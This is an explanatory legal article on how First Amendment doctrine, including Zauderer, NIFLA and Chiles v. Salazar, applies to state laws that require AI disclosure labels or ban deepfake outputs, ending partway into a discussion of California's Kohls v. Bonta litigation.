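# Constitutional limits on mandatory AI disclosure labels and output restrictions

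## The First Amendment tests that apply to labels and bans

The First Amendment bars government from abridging the freedom of speech. It originally restrained only Congress, but the Fourteenth Amendment extended it to state and local governments. States have written much of American AI law, and a good deal of that law regulates what a model must or may not output, or what its developer or user must or may not say. Developers, platforms and individual users have challenged several of these statutes. Judges decide the challenges with tests the Supreme Court developed for advertisements, newspapers and road signs, and the choice of test often determines who wins.

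The laws come in four main kinds. Some require a label on a piece of content. *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems*, a 2025 critique from the free-speech advocacy group FIRE, gives the example of Washington's HB 1170, a bill that would require AI providers to embed a hidden, machine-detectable disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems generate. Other laws require a notice that a user is talking to AI. *AI Disclosure Requirements*, a trade-press survey from AdExchanger, reports that California, New Jersey and Utah impose this duty on customer-service chatbots. A third kind requires developers to publish reports about their models. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) says that California's SB 53 requires developers of the most capable models to publish their safety frameworks and disclose how they assess and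 reduce risks. The fourth kind bans an output. North Dakota's HB 1320, which failed, would have made it a misdemeanor to produce, possess or share a deepfake (realistic media made or altered with software to show something that did not happen) without the consent of the person it depicts.

Legally required labels, notices and reports are compelled speech. Legislators often regard them as the gentler option. The Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Limitations on Disclosure Requirements* (2023) acknowledges that view but warns that disclosure rules can still violate the Free Speech Clause, which applies to laws that force people to speak as well as laws that punish them for speaking.

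### Government rules and company rules

The First Amendment restrains government and protects private parties, as the Supreme Court states at the start of *Manhattan Cmty. Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019). Goldman (2019) recounts in *Private Publishers Aren’t State Actors* that a private nonprofit ran New York's public-access cable channels for the city and suspended two producers after viewers complained about their video. The producers argued that the nonprofit had acted as the government because state law required the channels to accept everyone's programming, but the Court disagreed.

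A chatbot developer has weaker ties to government than that nonprofit did. When a company trains its model to refuse requests for fake images of politicians, a disappointed user has no First Amendment claim against the company. A statute that requires or forbids such refusals does raise a constitutional question, and the developer may be the one who sues. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), trade associations challenged a Texas law that stopped large social-media platforms from removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint. The Supreme Court found that Facebook's and YouTube's choices about what to show in their main feeds are protected expression, and that Texas could not override those choices merely to correct the balance of opinion.

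### Speech, content and the unprotected categories

A court first asks whether the law regulates speech or conduct. The most recent authority is the Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). Colorado had forbidden licensed counselors to practise conversion therapy on minors. Kaley Chiles, a counselor who only talks with clients, sued to stop the state from applying the law to those conversations. The lower courts treated the statute as a regulation of professional conduct and applied rational-basis review, which requires only a reasonable link to a legitimate aim. Eight justices held that this standard was too lenient. They reasoned that a law that usually governs conduct can still regulate speech when it is applied to someone who only speaks.

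The Supreme Court lets a state defend a burden on speech as incidental in two situations. The speech may be part of a separate crime, as an offer to sell contraband is. Or the law may restrict an expressive act for reasons unrelated to its message, as when a ban on outdoor fires applies to a protester burning a flag. For AI, lawyers first dispute whether a model's output is anyone's speech at all. A federal judge faced that question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over companion chatbots.

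If the law does regulate speech, the court asks whether it is content-based. The Supreme Court gave the leading definition in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), which treats a law as content-based if it applies to speech "because of the topic discussed or the idea or message expressed." Gilbert, Arizona, allowed "ideological" signs of up to 20 square feet to stay up indefinitely. Signs directing people to church services and similar events could be no larger than six square feet and could be displayed only from twelve hours before the event until one hour after it. The town cited a small church for leaving its signs up too long. Because the limits depended on a sign's message, the code was content-based on its face, despite the town's harmless motives. A law with neutral wording is also content-based if the government cannot justify it without reference to content, or adopted it because it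 disagreed with the message.

The Court narrowed the rule slightly in *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), holding that a sign rule is not content-based merely because someone must read the sign to apply it. Laws that compel speech are usually content-based because they dictate what the speaker says. The Congressional Research Service's *Free Speech* (2023) groups laws that compel speech based on content with laws that restrict it on that basis. Viewpoint discrimination, which means regulating one side of a subject and not the other, is even harder for the state to defend. The law let Chiles support a client's gender transition but not help a client who wanted to resist one, and the justices treated that asymmetry as the law's most serious defect.

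*United States v. Alvarez* (2012) lists the traditional categories of speech that fall outside ordinary First Amendment protection: incitement, obscenity, defamation, speech integral to criminal conduct, fighting words, child pornography, fraud, true threats, and speech presenting a grave and imminent threat that the government has the power to prevent. A deepfake used to defraud a bank customer falls under fraud, whatever software made it.

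A statement does not lose First Amendment protection merely because it is false. Xavier Alvarez, a newly elected member of a California water board, falsely claimed at a public meeting in 2007 that he had received the Congressional Medal of Honor. The Stolen Valor Act made the lie a crime carrying up to a year in prison, and the government argued that false statements have no First Amendment value of their own. Justice Kennedy, writing for four justices, answered that the older cases disparaging falsehood all involved a legally recognised harm, such as a ruined reputation or lost money. Even in those cases, the speaker generally had to know that the statement was false or be reckless about it. Perjury and lying to federal officials remain punishable because they damage government proceedings, but Kennedy refused to infer from them a general power to punish falsehood. Such a power, he wrote,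 would let the government draw up an endless list of subjects on which lying is a crime. This reasoning is a problem for deepfake laws, since a deepfake is false by definition and a statute that punishes it for that alone resembles the Stolen Valor Act.

### Commercial speech

Advertising gets less protection. The Supreme Court's *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corporation v. Public Service Commission* (1980) describes commercial speech as "expression related solely to the economic interests of the speaker and its audience," and, more narrowly, as speech proposing a transaction. Courts still disagree about how far the category extends beyond advertisements. The opinion gives two reasons for allowing regulation of what commercial speech says: sellers know their products well enough to check their claims, and the profit motive makes them hard to deter from advertising.

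New York's utility regulator had forbidden electric companies to advertise in ways that promoted the use of electricity. To judge the ban, the Court set out four questions, now called the Central Hudson test:

1. Does the speech concern lawful activity, and is it not misleading? If it fails on either count, the state may suppress it.
2. Is the government's interest substantial?
3. Does the regulation directly advance that interest? Remote or ineffective support is not enough.
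4. Is the regulation no more extensive than necessary to serve the interest?

Conserving energy was a substantial interest, and less advertising would probably reduce consumption. The ban failed on the fourth question because it also prohibited advertising for equipment that would save energy. Zauderer review, an even more lenient test, applies to compelled commercial disclosures that are purely factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome.

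### Strict scrutiny and the disagreement in *Alvarez*

Content-based laws that fall under none of these exceptions face strict scrutiny. The government must identify a compelling interest and prove that the restriction is actually necessary to serve it, which requires a direct causal link between the speech and the harm. It must also prove that no less restrictive means would work. A law can also fail by covering too little. The town of Gilbert could not justify tight limits on event signs as a way to reduce clutter while it allowed larger ideological signs that cluttered the town just as much. Content-neutral laws face intermediate scrutiny, which requires a substantial or important government interest unrelated to suppressing expression. Such laws must not burden much more speech than that interest requires.

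Kennedy's opinion in *Alvarez* is a good example of strict scrutiny, although it calls the test "exacting scrutiny," a term that now usually means a milder test for campaign-finance disclosure. He accepted that protecting the honour of the Medal was a compelling interest. But the government had no evidence that lies like Alvarez's lowered the public's regard for real recipients, and it could not show why counterspeech would fail. In fact, it had worked. People ridiculed Alvarez online, the press reported the lie, and a fellow board member called for his resignation.

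Justice Breyer, joined by Justice Kagan, agreed that the Act was invalid but applied intermediate scrutiny, which he understood as weighing the harm to speech against the law's aims and the alternatives. He reasoned that lies about easily checked facts contribute little to public debate, whereas laws against false statements about history, religion or the social sciences have often called for strict scrutiny. He was troubled by the Act's breadth, because it reached family conversations and barroom boasting, and a prosecutor could use it selectively against political opponents. He suggested that Congress could write a narrower statute that required proof of specific harm, or at least of materiality, or that covered only settings where such lies are likely to hurt someone. Three dissenters would have upheld the Act.

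Six justices rejected the law, but no five agreed on the test. Lower courts then look for the narrowest ground supporting the result, which gives a state defending a deepfake law some room to argue for Breyer's test. That argument is not easy to make in elections, because Breyer himself observed that although political lies are more likely to change what people do, prosecuting them is also more dangerous.

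### Facial challenges, vagueness and Section 230

Whether a challenge is as-applied or facial matters nearly as much as the test. An as-applied challenge attacks a law's use against one party. Chiles brought one, conceding that Colorado could ban physical interventions, and won. A facial challenge attacks the law in all or most of its uses. The challenger must normally show that the law has no valid applications, but in free-speech cases need only show that the unconstitutional applications are substantial in number compared with the legitimate ones.

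*Moody* made even this lower standard hard to meet. Courts had ruled on the Texas law and a similar Florida law by considering little beyond Facebook's News Feed and its nearest equivalents. The Supreme Court vacated both decisions. It said a judge must first determine everything the law covers, which might include how Gmail filters messages or how Etsy displays customer reviews. The judge must then decide which applications are valid and compare them with the invalid ones. Companies often sue before a law takes effect and ask for a preliminary injunction, which suspends enforcement while the case continues. At that stage there may not be enough evidence for the comparison, so a challenger with a strong case against one use of a law can fail to block the whole law.

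Vagueness is a separate objection, based on the constitutional guarantee of due process. A law is void for vagueness if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids or if it leaves officials free to enforce it as they please. Judges demand more precision when a law touches speech, because people who are unsure what it forbids will also avoid speech that it allows.

Courts can resolve some cases without applying these First Amendment tests, because judges prefer to decide a case on a statute rather than the Constitution when they can. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal statute from 1996, bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, and it overrides inconsistent state law. A platform sued over a deepfake that a user uploaded may therefore win under Section 230 without the court reaching the First Amendment. A developer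 whose own model generated the deepfake is in a weaker position, because the immunity does not cover a party responsible even "in part" for creating the content. Courts have not settled how that phrase applies to a model answering a user's prompt.

### An invented law: every AI-made image must carry a visible label

Suppose a state enacts that sentence. If the duty falls on platforms that host other people's pictures, Section 230 is an immediate issue. If it falls on the developer or the person who made the image, a court will probably reach the constitutional question.

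The state might then argue that it is regulating a product, as it does when it regulates how manufacturers label toys. A challenger would reply that the label is words on a picture, and that under *Chiles* a state cannot turn speech into conduct by renaming it. On content, the state has a fair point that the law depends on how an image was made and not on its subject, so a picture of a dragon needs the same label as a picture of a senator. The challenger would answer that the law still dictates a message. Few of the images would fall into an unprotected category of speech, since most AI images neither defraud nor defame anyone. A statute confined to images used in fraud would differ here, because fraud is unprotected.

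The test then depends on the image. A label on a shoe advertisement is a disclosure in commercial speech, so the parties would argue over whether Zauderer or Central Hudson applies. Political cartoons and gallery prints are not commercial speech, so requiring labels on them triggers strict scrutiny if the court has found the law content-based. To meet it, the state would need evidence that unlabelled images cause serious harm and that milder measures, such as a hidden watermark or a rule limited to realistic pictures of real people, would not be enough. FIRE argues that broad labelling could even make deception worse, because dishonest users will evade the duty and viewers will trust unlabelled images. That argument is relevant to whether the law is necessary under strict scrutiny and whether it directly advances the state's interest under Central Hudson.

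A cartoonist could bring an as-applied challenge limited to cartoons. A trade association seeking to void the whole law would also have to address how it applies to shoe advertisements. Both could question whether "AI-made" covers a photograph that a phone's software sharpened automatically.

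## Zauderer and NIFLA: when the state may make a business state facts

A state that requires a label on AI-made advertising will usually argue for Zauderer review because, as Sokhansanj and Arnold observe, most disclosure laws survive it. The test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel of the Supreme Court of Ohio* (1985), a U.S. Supreme Court case about a newspaper advertisement. In *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), or *NIFLA*, five justices of the Court refused to apply it to a notice that mentioned abortion. Lower courts have disagreed about the test's limits ever since.

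### The lawyer's advertisement

In the spring of 1982, Philip Zauderer, a lawyer in Columbus, Ohio, advertised in 36 newspapers, offering to represent women injured by the Dalkon Shield. This intrauterine contraceptive had left the market in 1974 amid evidence of health problems. The advertisement included a drawing of the device, told readers not to assume it was too late to sue, and promised that clients who recovered nothing would owe no legal fees. It drew more than 200 inquiries, and Zauderer filed suits for 106 women.

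Ohio disciplinary officials charged Zauderer with breaking state rules that banned nearly all illustrations in lawyers' advertisements and barred lawyers from taking on clients whom they had advised, unasked, to sue. The officials also called his promise about fees deceptive because the advertisement did not mention costs. A client who lost would owe no "fees" (the lawyer's pay) but might still owe "costs" (the expenses of the litigation). Ohio's highest court publicly reprimanded him on all these grounds.

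The Supreme Court reversed the reprimand for the drawing and the advice, which Ohio had prohibited. Ohio had conceded that the drawing was accurate, and it had no evidence that only a complete ban could stop lawyers from misleading people with pictures. But six of the eight participating justices upheld the reprimand for omitting the costs, which Ohio had required Zauderer to disclose, even though the state had offered no survey or similar proof that the omission was misleading.

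Zauderer had argued that rules compelling speech should face the same test as rules forbidding it, and he had good precedent for this. In *West Virginia v. Barnette* (1943), which barred schools from forcing children to salute the flag, the Court had even suggested that government needs stronger reasons to compel a statement than to forbid one. Justice White, writing for the majority in *Zauderer*, replied that *Barnette* and similar cases concerned politics, religion and other matters of opinion, while Ohio had required an advertiser to state a fact about his own terms of business.

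White reasoned that the First Amendment protects advertising mainly because consumers benefit from the information in it. Omitting a relevant fact gives consumers less information, so an advertiser's constitutional interest in withholding it is "minimal." A disclosure rule also leaves him free to say everything he wanted to say.

This reasoning lowers the state's burden in litigation. White refused to strike down a disclosure rule merely because a challenger could imagine a milder alternative. He also let the state address one part of a problem and leave the rest alone, which strict scrutiny did not allow the town of Gilbert to do. But the argument works only for speech that the Constitution protects because it is useful to buyers.

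### What the test requires

The required statement must be purely factual. Whether a losing client owes costs depends on the contract and the law, not on anyone's opinion. A rule that made lawyers describe their own fees as excessive would fail this requirement.

The disclosure must also be uncontroversial, a word Justice White never defined. He used the phrase "purely factual and uncontroversial" to describe what Ohio had demanded, and later courts made it a requirement. The same sentence in *Zauderer* describes the information as concerning the terms on which the lawyer's services would be available. Those words attracted little notice until *NIFLA*.

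The rule must be reasonably related to the state's interest in preventing deception. White reasoned that many ordinary readers of the advertisement would conclude that they could lose the case and pay nothing, because people often use "fees" and "costs" interchangeably. He thought this so obvious that Ohio did not need a survey to prove it.

Finally, the rule must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome, because heavy disclosure duties can discourage people from advertising at all. Stating costs did not burden Zauderer much, since his advertisement contained nothing about costs or rates. White criticised Ohio, however, for never specifying exactly what lawyers had to disclose. He accepted a reprimand under these rules but warned that disbarring a lawyer under them might violate due process.

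Justice Brennan, joined by Justice Marshall, thought the majority had exaggerated the difference between forcing speech and forbidding it. In a case about newspapers, the Court had recognised that an order to publish is as much a command as an order not to. Brennan would have upheld a disclosure rule only if it directly advanced a substantial interest and went no further than reasonably necessary, a standard close to the Central Hudson test.

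### Meat, phones, cigarettes and soft drinks

Ohio was correcting a misleading advertisement. Many product labels are meant instead to give buyers information that the seller has no reason to volunteer. Lower courts had to decide whether Zauderer review covered those labels too.

In *American Meat Institute v. USDA* (2014), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that *Zauderer*'s lenient test applies to more than the correction of deceptive advertising. The Department of Agriculture required labels on cuts of meat to name the countries where the animal was born, raised and slaughtered, and meat companies argued that the test didn't cover such a rule. The full court reasoned that a seller's interest in withholding a plain fact is just as slight when the state has another good reason for requiring it. It found good reasons in the long history of origin labels, shoppers'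 demand for them, and their usefulness during an outbreak of food-borne disease. A state that wants a label on AI-made advertising could naturally cite this decision, since both labels tell buyers where something came from without judging its quality.

A warning is harder to defend because it suggests that the product may be dangerous. Berkeley, California, required phone retailers to tell customers that carrying a phone in a trouser or shirt pocket might expose them to more radio-frequency radiation than federal guidelines allow. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, sued. In *CTIA v. Berkeley* (2019), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, upheld the ordinance under Zauderer review. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that the court acknowledged disagreement about how dangerous the radiation is.

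Lawsuits over cigarette warnings have tested what counts as "factual." A federal rule requires the warnings to combine text with realistic pictures of smoking's effects, such as diseased organs, and to cover half of the front and back of each pack and a fifth of each advertisement. Tobacco companies argued that the pictures were meant to provoke emotion and so were not purely factual. The Fifth Circuit rejected that argument in *R.J. Reynolds v. FDA* (2024) and upheld the warnings under *Zauderer*, reasoning that a picture can upset people and still be accurate.

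San Francisco required certain advertisements for sugary drinks to devote 20% of their area to a warning about obesity, diabetes and tooth decay. In *American Beverage Association v. San Francisco* (2019), an eleven-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit held that the warning was probably unduly burdensome, because the city had not shown that it needed that much space and its own evidence indicated that a warning half the size could work as well. The 20% figure is not a constitutional ceiling, since the Fifth Circuit later accepted the same share for cigarette advertisements. But a legislature that sets the size of an AI label without testing smaller ones risks the same result as San Francisco.

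### California's two notices

California had nearly 200 "crisis pregnancy centres," largely Christian organisations that offer pregnancy-related services and try to dissuade women from having abortions. In 2015 the state required clinics with a state medical licence to give one notice and facilities without a licence to give another.

A licensed clinic had to tell its clients that California offered eligible women free or low-cost contraception, prenatal care and abortion, and give them a county telephone number. An unlicensed facility had to state that California had not licensed it as a medical facility and that no licensed medical provider supervised its services. The facility had to post this notice in 48-point type at its entrance and in a waiting area, and include it in its advertisements. Two centres and an association of centres sued, and the lower courts refused to suspend either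 requirement. The Supreme Court reversed, five to four.

Justice Thomas, writing for the majority, held that Zauderer review did not cover the licensed clinics' notice because the notice described the state's programmes, not the clinics' own services. Those programmes also included abortion, which he called "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic" and which California was making clinics advertise even though they existed to oppose it.

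The Court also rejected the state's analogy to informed consent. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), since overruled on the right to abortion, the Court had upheld a Pennsylvania law requiring doctors to describe the risks of an abortion before performing one. Thomas treated that law as part of the regulation of a medical procedure. California's notice went to every client, whether or not she had a procedure, and did not mention any procedure's risks.

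Thomas found that the licensed clinics' notice would fail even intermediate scrutiny. California said it wanted poor women to know about its services, yet it exempted most of its nearly 1,000 community clinics, which served more than 5.6 million patients a year. It could also have run its own publicity campaign or posted the information on public property near the centres. The state said it had already tried advertising, but it had no evidence that the campaign had failed. Thomas added that even a weak public response would not entitle California to make the clinics deliver its message.

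The unlicensed facilities' notice is in some ways more instructive because it looks like an ordinary disclosure, in which a business states a true and relevant fact about itself. Thomas assumed that *Zauderer* applied, and California still lost. He required the state to prove that the notice addressed a more than hypothetical harm and extended "no broader than reasonably necessary." White had used neither phrase to judge the disclosure in *Zauderer*, and the second is close to what Brennan had wanted in 1985.

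California could not meet that burden. Its legislature had said that women needed to know when licensed professionals were treating them, but at oral argument the state denied that the law was based on women mistaking these centres for something else. Thomas also found that the notice burdened speech too heavily. A billboard reading "Choose Life" would need a 29-word government statement in as many as 13 languages, and few facilities would put one up on those terms. The law's coverage was also odd. A facility offering pregnancy tests had to display the notice, while one across the street offering non-prescription contraceptives did not, although a woman could just as easily mistake either for a licensed clinic.

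This part of the ruling was provisional because the case had reached the justices at the preliminary-injunction stage. The majority left California free to gather better evidence, and it expressed no view on a similar notice that was better supported or less burdensome.

Justice Kennedy joined the majority but also wrote a concurrence, joined by three of the other four justices in the majority, saying that the law appeared to discriminate by viewpoint as well. He wrote that California had required mainly anti-abortion centres to promote the state's preferred message, and that the exemptions suggested it might have singled them out for their beliefs. AI-label laws rarely have this problem, because they usually cover everyone who uses a given technology. A law that covered only the AI companies a legislature disliked would be open to the same objection.

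### The warnings that *NIFLA* spared, and the dissent

The NIFLA majority tried to limit the decision's effect on other laws by saying that it did not question "health and safety warnings long considered permissible" or factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. A label on AI-generated content is too new to count as a long-accepted warning, so a state defending one would have to argue that it is a factual and uncontroversial disclosure about a commercial product.

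Justice Breyer, dissenting with Justices Ginsburg, Sotomayor and Kagan, doubted the assurance. He wrote that virtually every disclosure law requires someone to deliver a particular message, and so is content-based under the majority's definition. He listed some that fit neither of the majority's exceptions: California hospitals must tell parents about child seat belts, New York City requires signs by lifts showing where the stairs are, and San Francisco landlords must explain rubbish disposal to tenants. The majority had not explained how judges should distinguish the protected warnings from other disclosures. Breyer feared that judges would uphold the disclosure laws they liked and strike down the others.

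Breyer also argued that the law should treat both sides of the abortion debate alike. If Pennsylvania could require doctors to tell women considering abortion about adoption and childbirth, California should be able to require clinics to tell pregnant women about abortion. Thomas answered that Pennsylvania's law concerned consent to a procedure. Breyer rejected that distinction because pregnancy and childbirth also carry medical risks, and he cited an earlier finding that childbirth is 14 times as likely as abortion to result in the woman's death.

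On the unlicensed facilities, Breyer accused the majority of applying a standard from cases about speech restrictions. He thought it self-evident that a patient might assume that a place offering ultrasounds had qualified medical staff, just as White had thought it self-evident that people confuse fees with costs. Breyer's criticism has force, because *Zauderer* let a state rely on common sense about what misleads people. After *NIFLA*, a cautious legislature will collect evidence before it requires even a simple statement of fact.

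### A disputed fact or a disputed topic

The majority in *NIFLA* called the topic of abortion controversial. Breyer replied that the topic was controversial but the required statement was not, because nobody disputed that California offered the services. Courts have argued about this distinction ever since. It matters for AI because a label such as "this image was made with AI" can be plainly true even while AI is politically controversial.

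On the narrower reading, a disclosure is controversial only if people reasonably dispute whether it is true. This fits White's contrast between facts and matters of opinion. Judges can also assess a factual dispute with evidence, whereas political controversy is hard to measure and changes over time. A company that objects to a disclosure could help create a controversy by campaigning against it. If any link to a contested subject made a disclosure controversial, a routine statement could lose its legal protection because of an election.

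The opposing view is that "uncontroversial" must add something to "purely factual," or White would not have needed both terms. A government can promote a position by choosing which true statements businesses must make, and a speaker may reasonably resent having to convey that position. The strongest textual support for this view is *NIFLA*'s use of the word "topic." That support is weaker than it looks, because the majority also refused the lenient test on the ground that the notice did not concern the clinics' own services.

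The Ninth Circuit has used both ideas. It upheld Berkeley's phone notice because, in Sokhansanj and Arnold's account, retailers did not have to "take sides in a heated political controversy." The court reasoned that a true statement does not become controversial merely because someone can connect it to a controversial issue. But later panels rejected warnings on subjects far from party politics. California requires businesses to warn people about chemicals it lists as causing cancer. Acrylamide, which forms when starchy foods are fried or roasted, is on the list because of animal studies, but scientists disagree about whether the amounts in food cause cancer in people. In *California Chamber of Commerce v. Council for Education and Research on Toxics* (2022), the court held that this disagreement made the warning controversial.

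It reached a similar result on the weedkiller glyphosate in *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023). An agency of the World Health Organization had classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic, while the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency and other regulators disagreed. California proposed a longer warning that described both positions. The court rejected that version too, because its overall message would still make consumers think glyphosate was more dangerous than most regulators believed.

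These rulings are partly consistent with *CTIA*. Berkeley's notice reported what federal guidelines required, and nobody disputed that the guidelines existed, whereas the standard acrylamide warning asserted the contested danger itself. But the longer glyphosate warning failed even though it also accurately reported what official bodies had concluded. The Ninth Circuit therefore appears to consider both whether each sentence is true and what consumers will infer from the disclosure, which makes its decisions harder to predict.

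The Fifth Circuit combined the two readings in its 2024 cigarette case. It treated a factual statement as controversial if its truth is unsettled or if its subject is inherently a live and contentious political dispute. The danger of smoking is neither, so the warnings passed. Challengers can attack a required disclosure on either ground, although the word "inherently" should keep a plain fact from counting as controversial when it has only a loose connection to politics.

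A bare statement that software generated an advertisement should satisfy either reading, as long as the law defines "generated" clearly enough for the statement to be true. A label calling the same advertisement "manipulated" or "deceptive" is more vulnerable because it passes judgment on the content. Sokhansanj and Arnold see a similar pattern in recent decisions, in which judges seem more suspicious of disclosures that present a product as harmful, or otherwise undercut the company's message, than of those that explain how the product works. No court has adopted this as a formal rule, as they acknowledge, but the pattern helps explain why the Ninth Circuit, in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), blocked a requirement that social-media companies report how they handle categories such as hate speech and misinformation.

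### Disclosure without deception

The other continuing dispute is whether Zauderer review applies when the state is not trying to prevent deception. An advertisement can show a real coat on an AI-generated model without misleading anyone about the coat, but a state may still think buyers should know that the model is AI-generated. If Zauderer's lenient test covers only disclosures meant to prevent deception, the state would have to defend the label under Central Hudson.

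Those who favour the limit point to the holding in *Zauderer*, which approves disclosure rules "reasonably related to the State's interest in preventing deception of consumers." Sokhansanj and Arnold note that the Supreme Court has applied the test only in that setting. The limit can also be defended on principle. A misleading statement has little First Amendment value, so requiring the speaker to correct it does little First Amendment harm, but an honest advertiser has nothing to correct. If public interest in a fact were enough, a state could require sellers to print almost anything true about themselves, including their political donations.

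The argument for applying Zauderer beyond deceptive advertising relies on White's reasoning. He called the advertiser's interest minimal because consumers value information, which they do whether or not an advertisement has misled them. Most lower courts have accepted this argument, and Sokhansanj and Arnold describe the deception-only view as a minority position. Requirements to disclose political donations could still fail Zauderer's other conditions, since such information has little to do with the product and may well be controversial.

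Both sides can cite *NIFLA* on whether *Zauderer* covers only disclosures that prevent deception. The majority left open what kind of state interest would justify a notice like the one for unlicensed facilities, which suggests that it had not confined the test to deception. Its assurance about disclosures on commercial products did not mention deception either. But the majority also required proof of a real harm, which a state may struggle to provide if its only reason is that customers would like to know. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the Supreme Court briefly described the exception as covering factual, noncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech, again without mentioning deception. That description helps states, but disclosure was not at issue in *Chiles*, so a lower court need not treat it as a decision on the point.

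Courts also differ on when Zauderer and Central Hudson apply. Some apply Zauderer to required commercial disclosures and Central Hudson to restrictions on commercial speech. Others treat Zauderer as a lenient exception, so a disclosure that fails its conditions can still be upheld under Central Hudson. Sokhansanj and Arnold add that some judges begin with Central Hudson and, if the law satisfies it, never decide whether Zauderer applied. A legislature can protect a disclosure law by preparing it to meet Central Hudson, the harder test. To do so, it needs evidence of the harm, some reason to think that the label reduces it, and wording no longer than the purpose requires.

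### Speech by professionals after *Chiles*

California had won in the Ninth Circuit by arguing that the licensed clinics' notice regulated "professional speech." Several appeals courts had defined this category as personalised advice from people who need a state licence to practise, and had applied a weaker test to it. The majority in *NIFLA* refused to recognise the category. Thomas observed that it could include bartenders and barbers, and that one court had applied it to a fortune teller. Recognising it would let a state weaken anyone's First Amendment rights by requiring a licence.

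Thomas also thought that professional advice needs protection from government. Doctors disagree in good faith about medical marijuana, and marriage counsellors about divorce. Authoritarian governments have dictated what doctors tell patients. Ceaușescu's Romania, for example, tried to raise the birth rate by forbidding advice about birth control. But Thomas left open the possibility of treating professional speech as a separate category with less protection, if a state produced persuasive evidence of a long tradition of regulating it.

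Colorado defended its conversion-therapy ban against Kaley Chiles by relying on the history of medical licensing, informed-consent laws and malpractice suits. Justice Gorsuch, writing for the Supreme Court on 31 March 2026, examined each tradition separately and would not let Colorado combine them into a general power over substandard advice. Licensing laws had traditionally dealt with a practitioner's qualifications, and the first state law licensing counsellors apparently dated only from 1976. Informed-consent laws apply to physical procedures and usually require the disclosure of plain facts. A malpractice plaintiff must prove that the professional's breach of duty caused an injury, whereas Colorado could punish Chiles for expressing a forbidden view without showing that it had harmed anyone.

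*Chiles* extends *NIFLA*, which concerned a standard notice that the state had written for clinics to distribute. Chiles wanted to speak to individual clients as part of their treatment, where a state's claim to supervise a profession is strongest, and her licence still did not reduce the protection for her speech. Bloomberg Law's *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (2026) suggests that the ruling could significantly limit the professional-speech defence in disputes over other medical laws. The majority preserved the exceptions for factual commercial disclosures and for rules that burden speech only incidentally. A law requiring therapists to tell clients about the use of AI would therefore have to qualify under one of those exceptions or face stricter review, even though therapists are licensed.

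Justice Jackson, the only dissenter, argued that the state was regulating a treatment that happened to consist of words. She wrote that standards of care always favour some views over others. For example, a state may stop a dietician from telling an anorexic patient to eat less. She warned that the decision could put speech-only treatments beyond regulation. Gorsuch answered that the American Psychiatric Association once classified homosexuality as a mental disorder. Under Jackson's approach, a state could then have forbidden counsellors to affirm their gay clients, and the courts would probably have upheld the ban.

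Justice Kagan, in a concurrence joined by Justice Sotomayor, agreed with the result because Colorado had suppressed one side of a debate. She considered a content-based law that favours neither side a harder question. In her view, the Court has often relaxed its scrutiny of such laws when there is no realistic danger that officials are suppressing ideas, and she suggested that some rules about speech in doctors' and counsellors' offices might qualify for this relaxed scrutiny. Only two justices took that position, but states can use it to argue for disclosure rules that apply to every practitioner regardless of opinion, including some that fall outside *Zauderer*.

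## California's election deepfake laws: Kohls v. Bonta

On 17 September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws against election deepfakes. AB 2839 regulated the people who post them, and AB 2655 the platforms that host them. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, which challenged both laws, a federal judge had to apply the rules on false speech and compelled labels to political satire made with AI. California lost on AB 2839 under the First Amendment and on AB 2655 under Section 230.

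### The parody video and the two laws

On 26 July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts political comedy as "Mr Reagan," released a mock campaign advertisement for Vice President Kamala Harris. In it, an AI imitation of her voice calls her "the ultimate diversity hire." Kohls put the word "parody" in the title. Elon Musk's repost that day drew more than 100 million views, according to Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026), a brief for Kohls and several co-plaintiffs. Two days later Newsom wrote that the video "should be illegal" and promised to sign a bill within weeks. Kohls's lawyers sued minutes after Newsom signed it, according to their case page, Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024).

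AB 2839 banned certain "materially deceptive" election content. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), this meant audio or visual media that someone intentionally created or altered digitally so that it would "falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record." The ban covered fakes showing politicians doing or saying things they had not, if the fake was reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. It also covered fakes of election officials, ballots and voting machines that were likely to undermine confidence in a result. Barth (2025), in *Babylon Bee Gets Last Laugh, Federal Judge Finds CA 'Deepfake' Law Unconstitutional*, reports that the ban applied for 120 days before an election. Anyone who received such content could seek an injunction,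 damages and legal fees, even against a person who had only republished it.

Candidates could post fakes of themselves if they added a disclaimer. Satirists also had to add one, in a prescribed type size: "This [media] has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody." The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute says legislators replaced an outright exemption for satire with this label requirement.

AB 2655 applied to platforms with at least a million California users. X Corp.'s *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026) sets out their duties. They had to give Californians an easy way to report deceptive media and answer each report within 36 hours. In the 120 days before an election, they had to remove reported fakes that met the statute's conditions within 72 hours. Outside that window, starting six months before the election, they could leave a fake up but had to label it as manipulated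 and "not authentic." Candidates and officials who disagreed with a platform's response could seek a court order, as could the attorney general and district and city attorneys. Nobody could sue a platform under the law for removing too much. The law exempted satire and parody but did not define them.

Judge John Mendez suspended AB 2839 on 2 October 2024, about a month before the presidential election. He left in force only a disclaimer rule for audio, according to the docket reproduced in *Kohls v. Bonta* (Pollard, 2025). The satirical website The Babylon Bee joined the case, as did the platforms X and Rumble and Kelly Chang Rickert, a lawyer who shares satirical material. California agreed not to enforce AB 2655 in the meantime. Mendez issued his final ruling on AB 2839 on 29 August 2025.

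### Content, viewpoint and speaker

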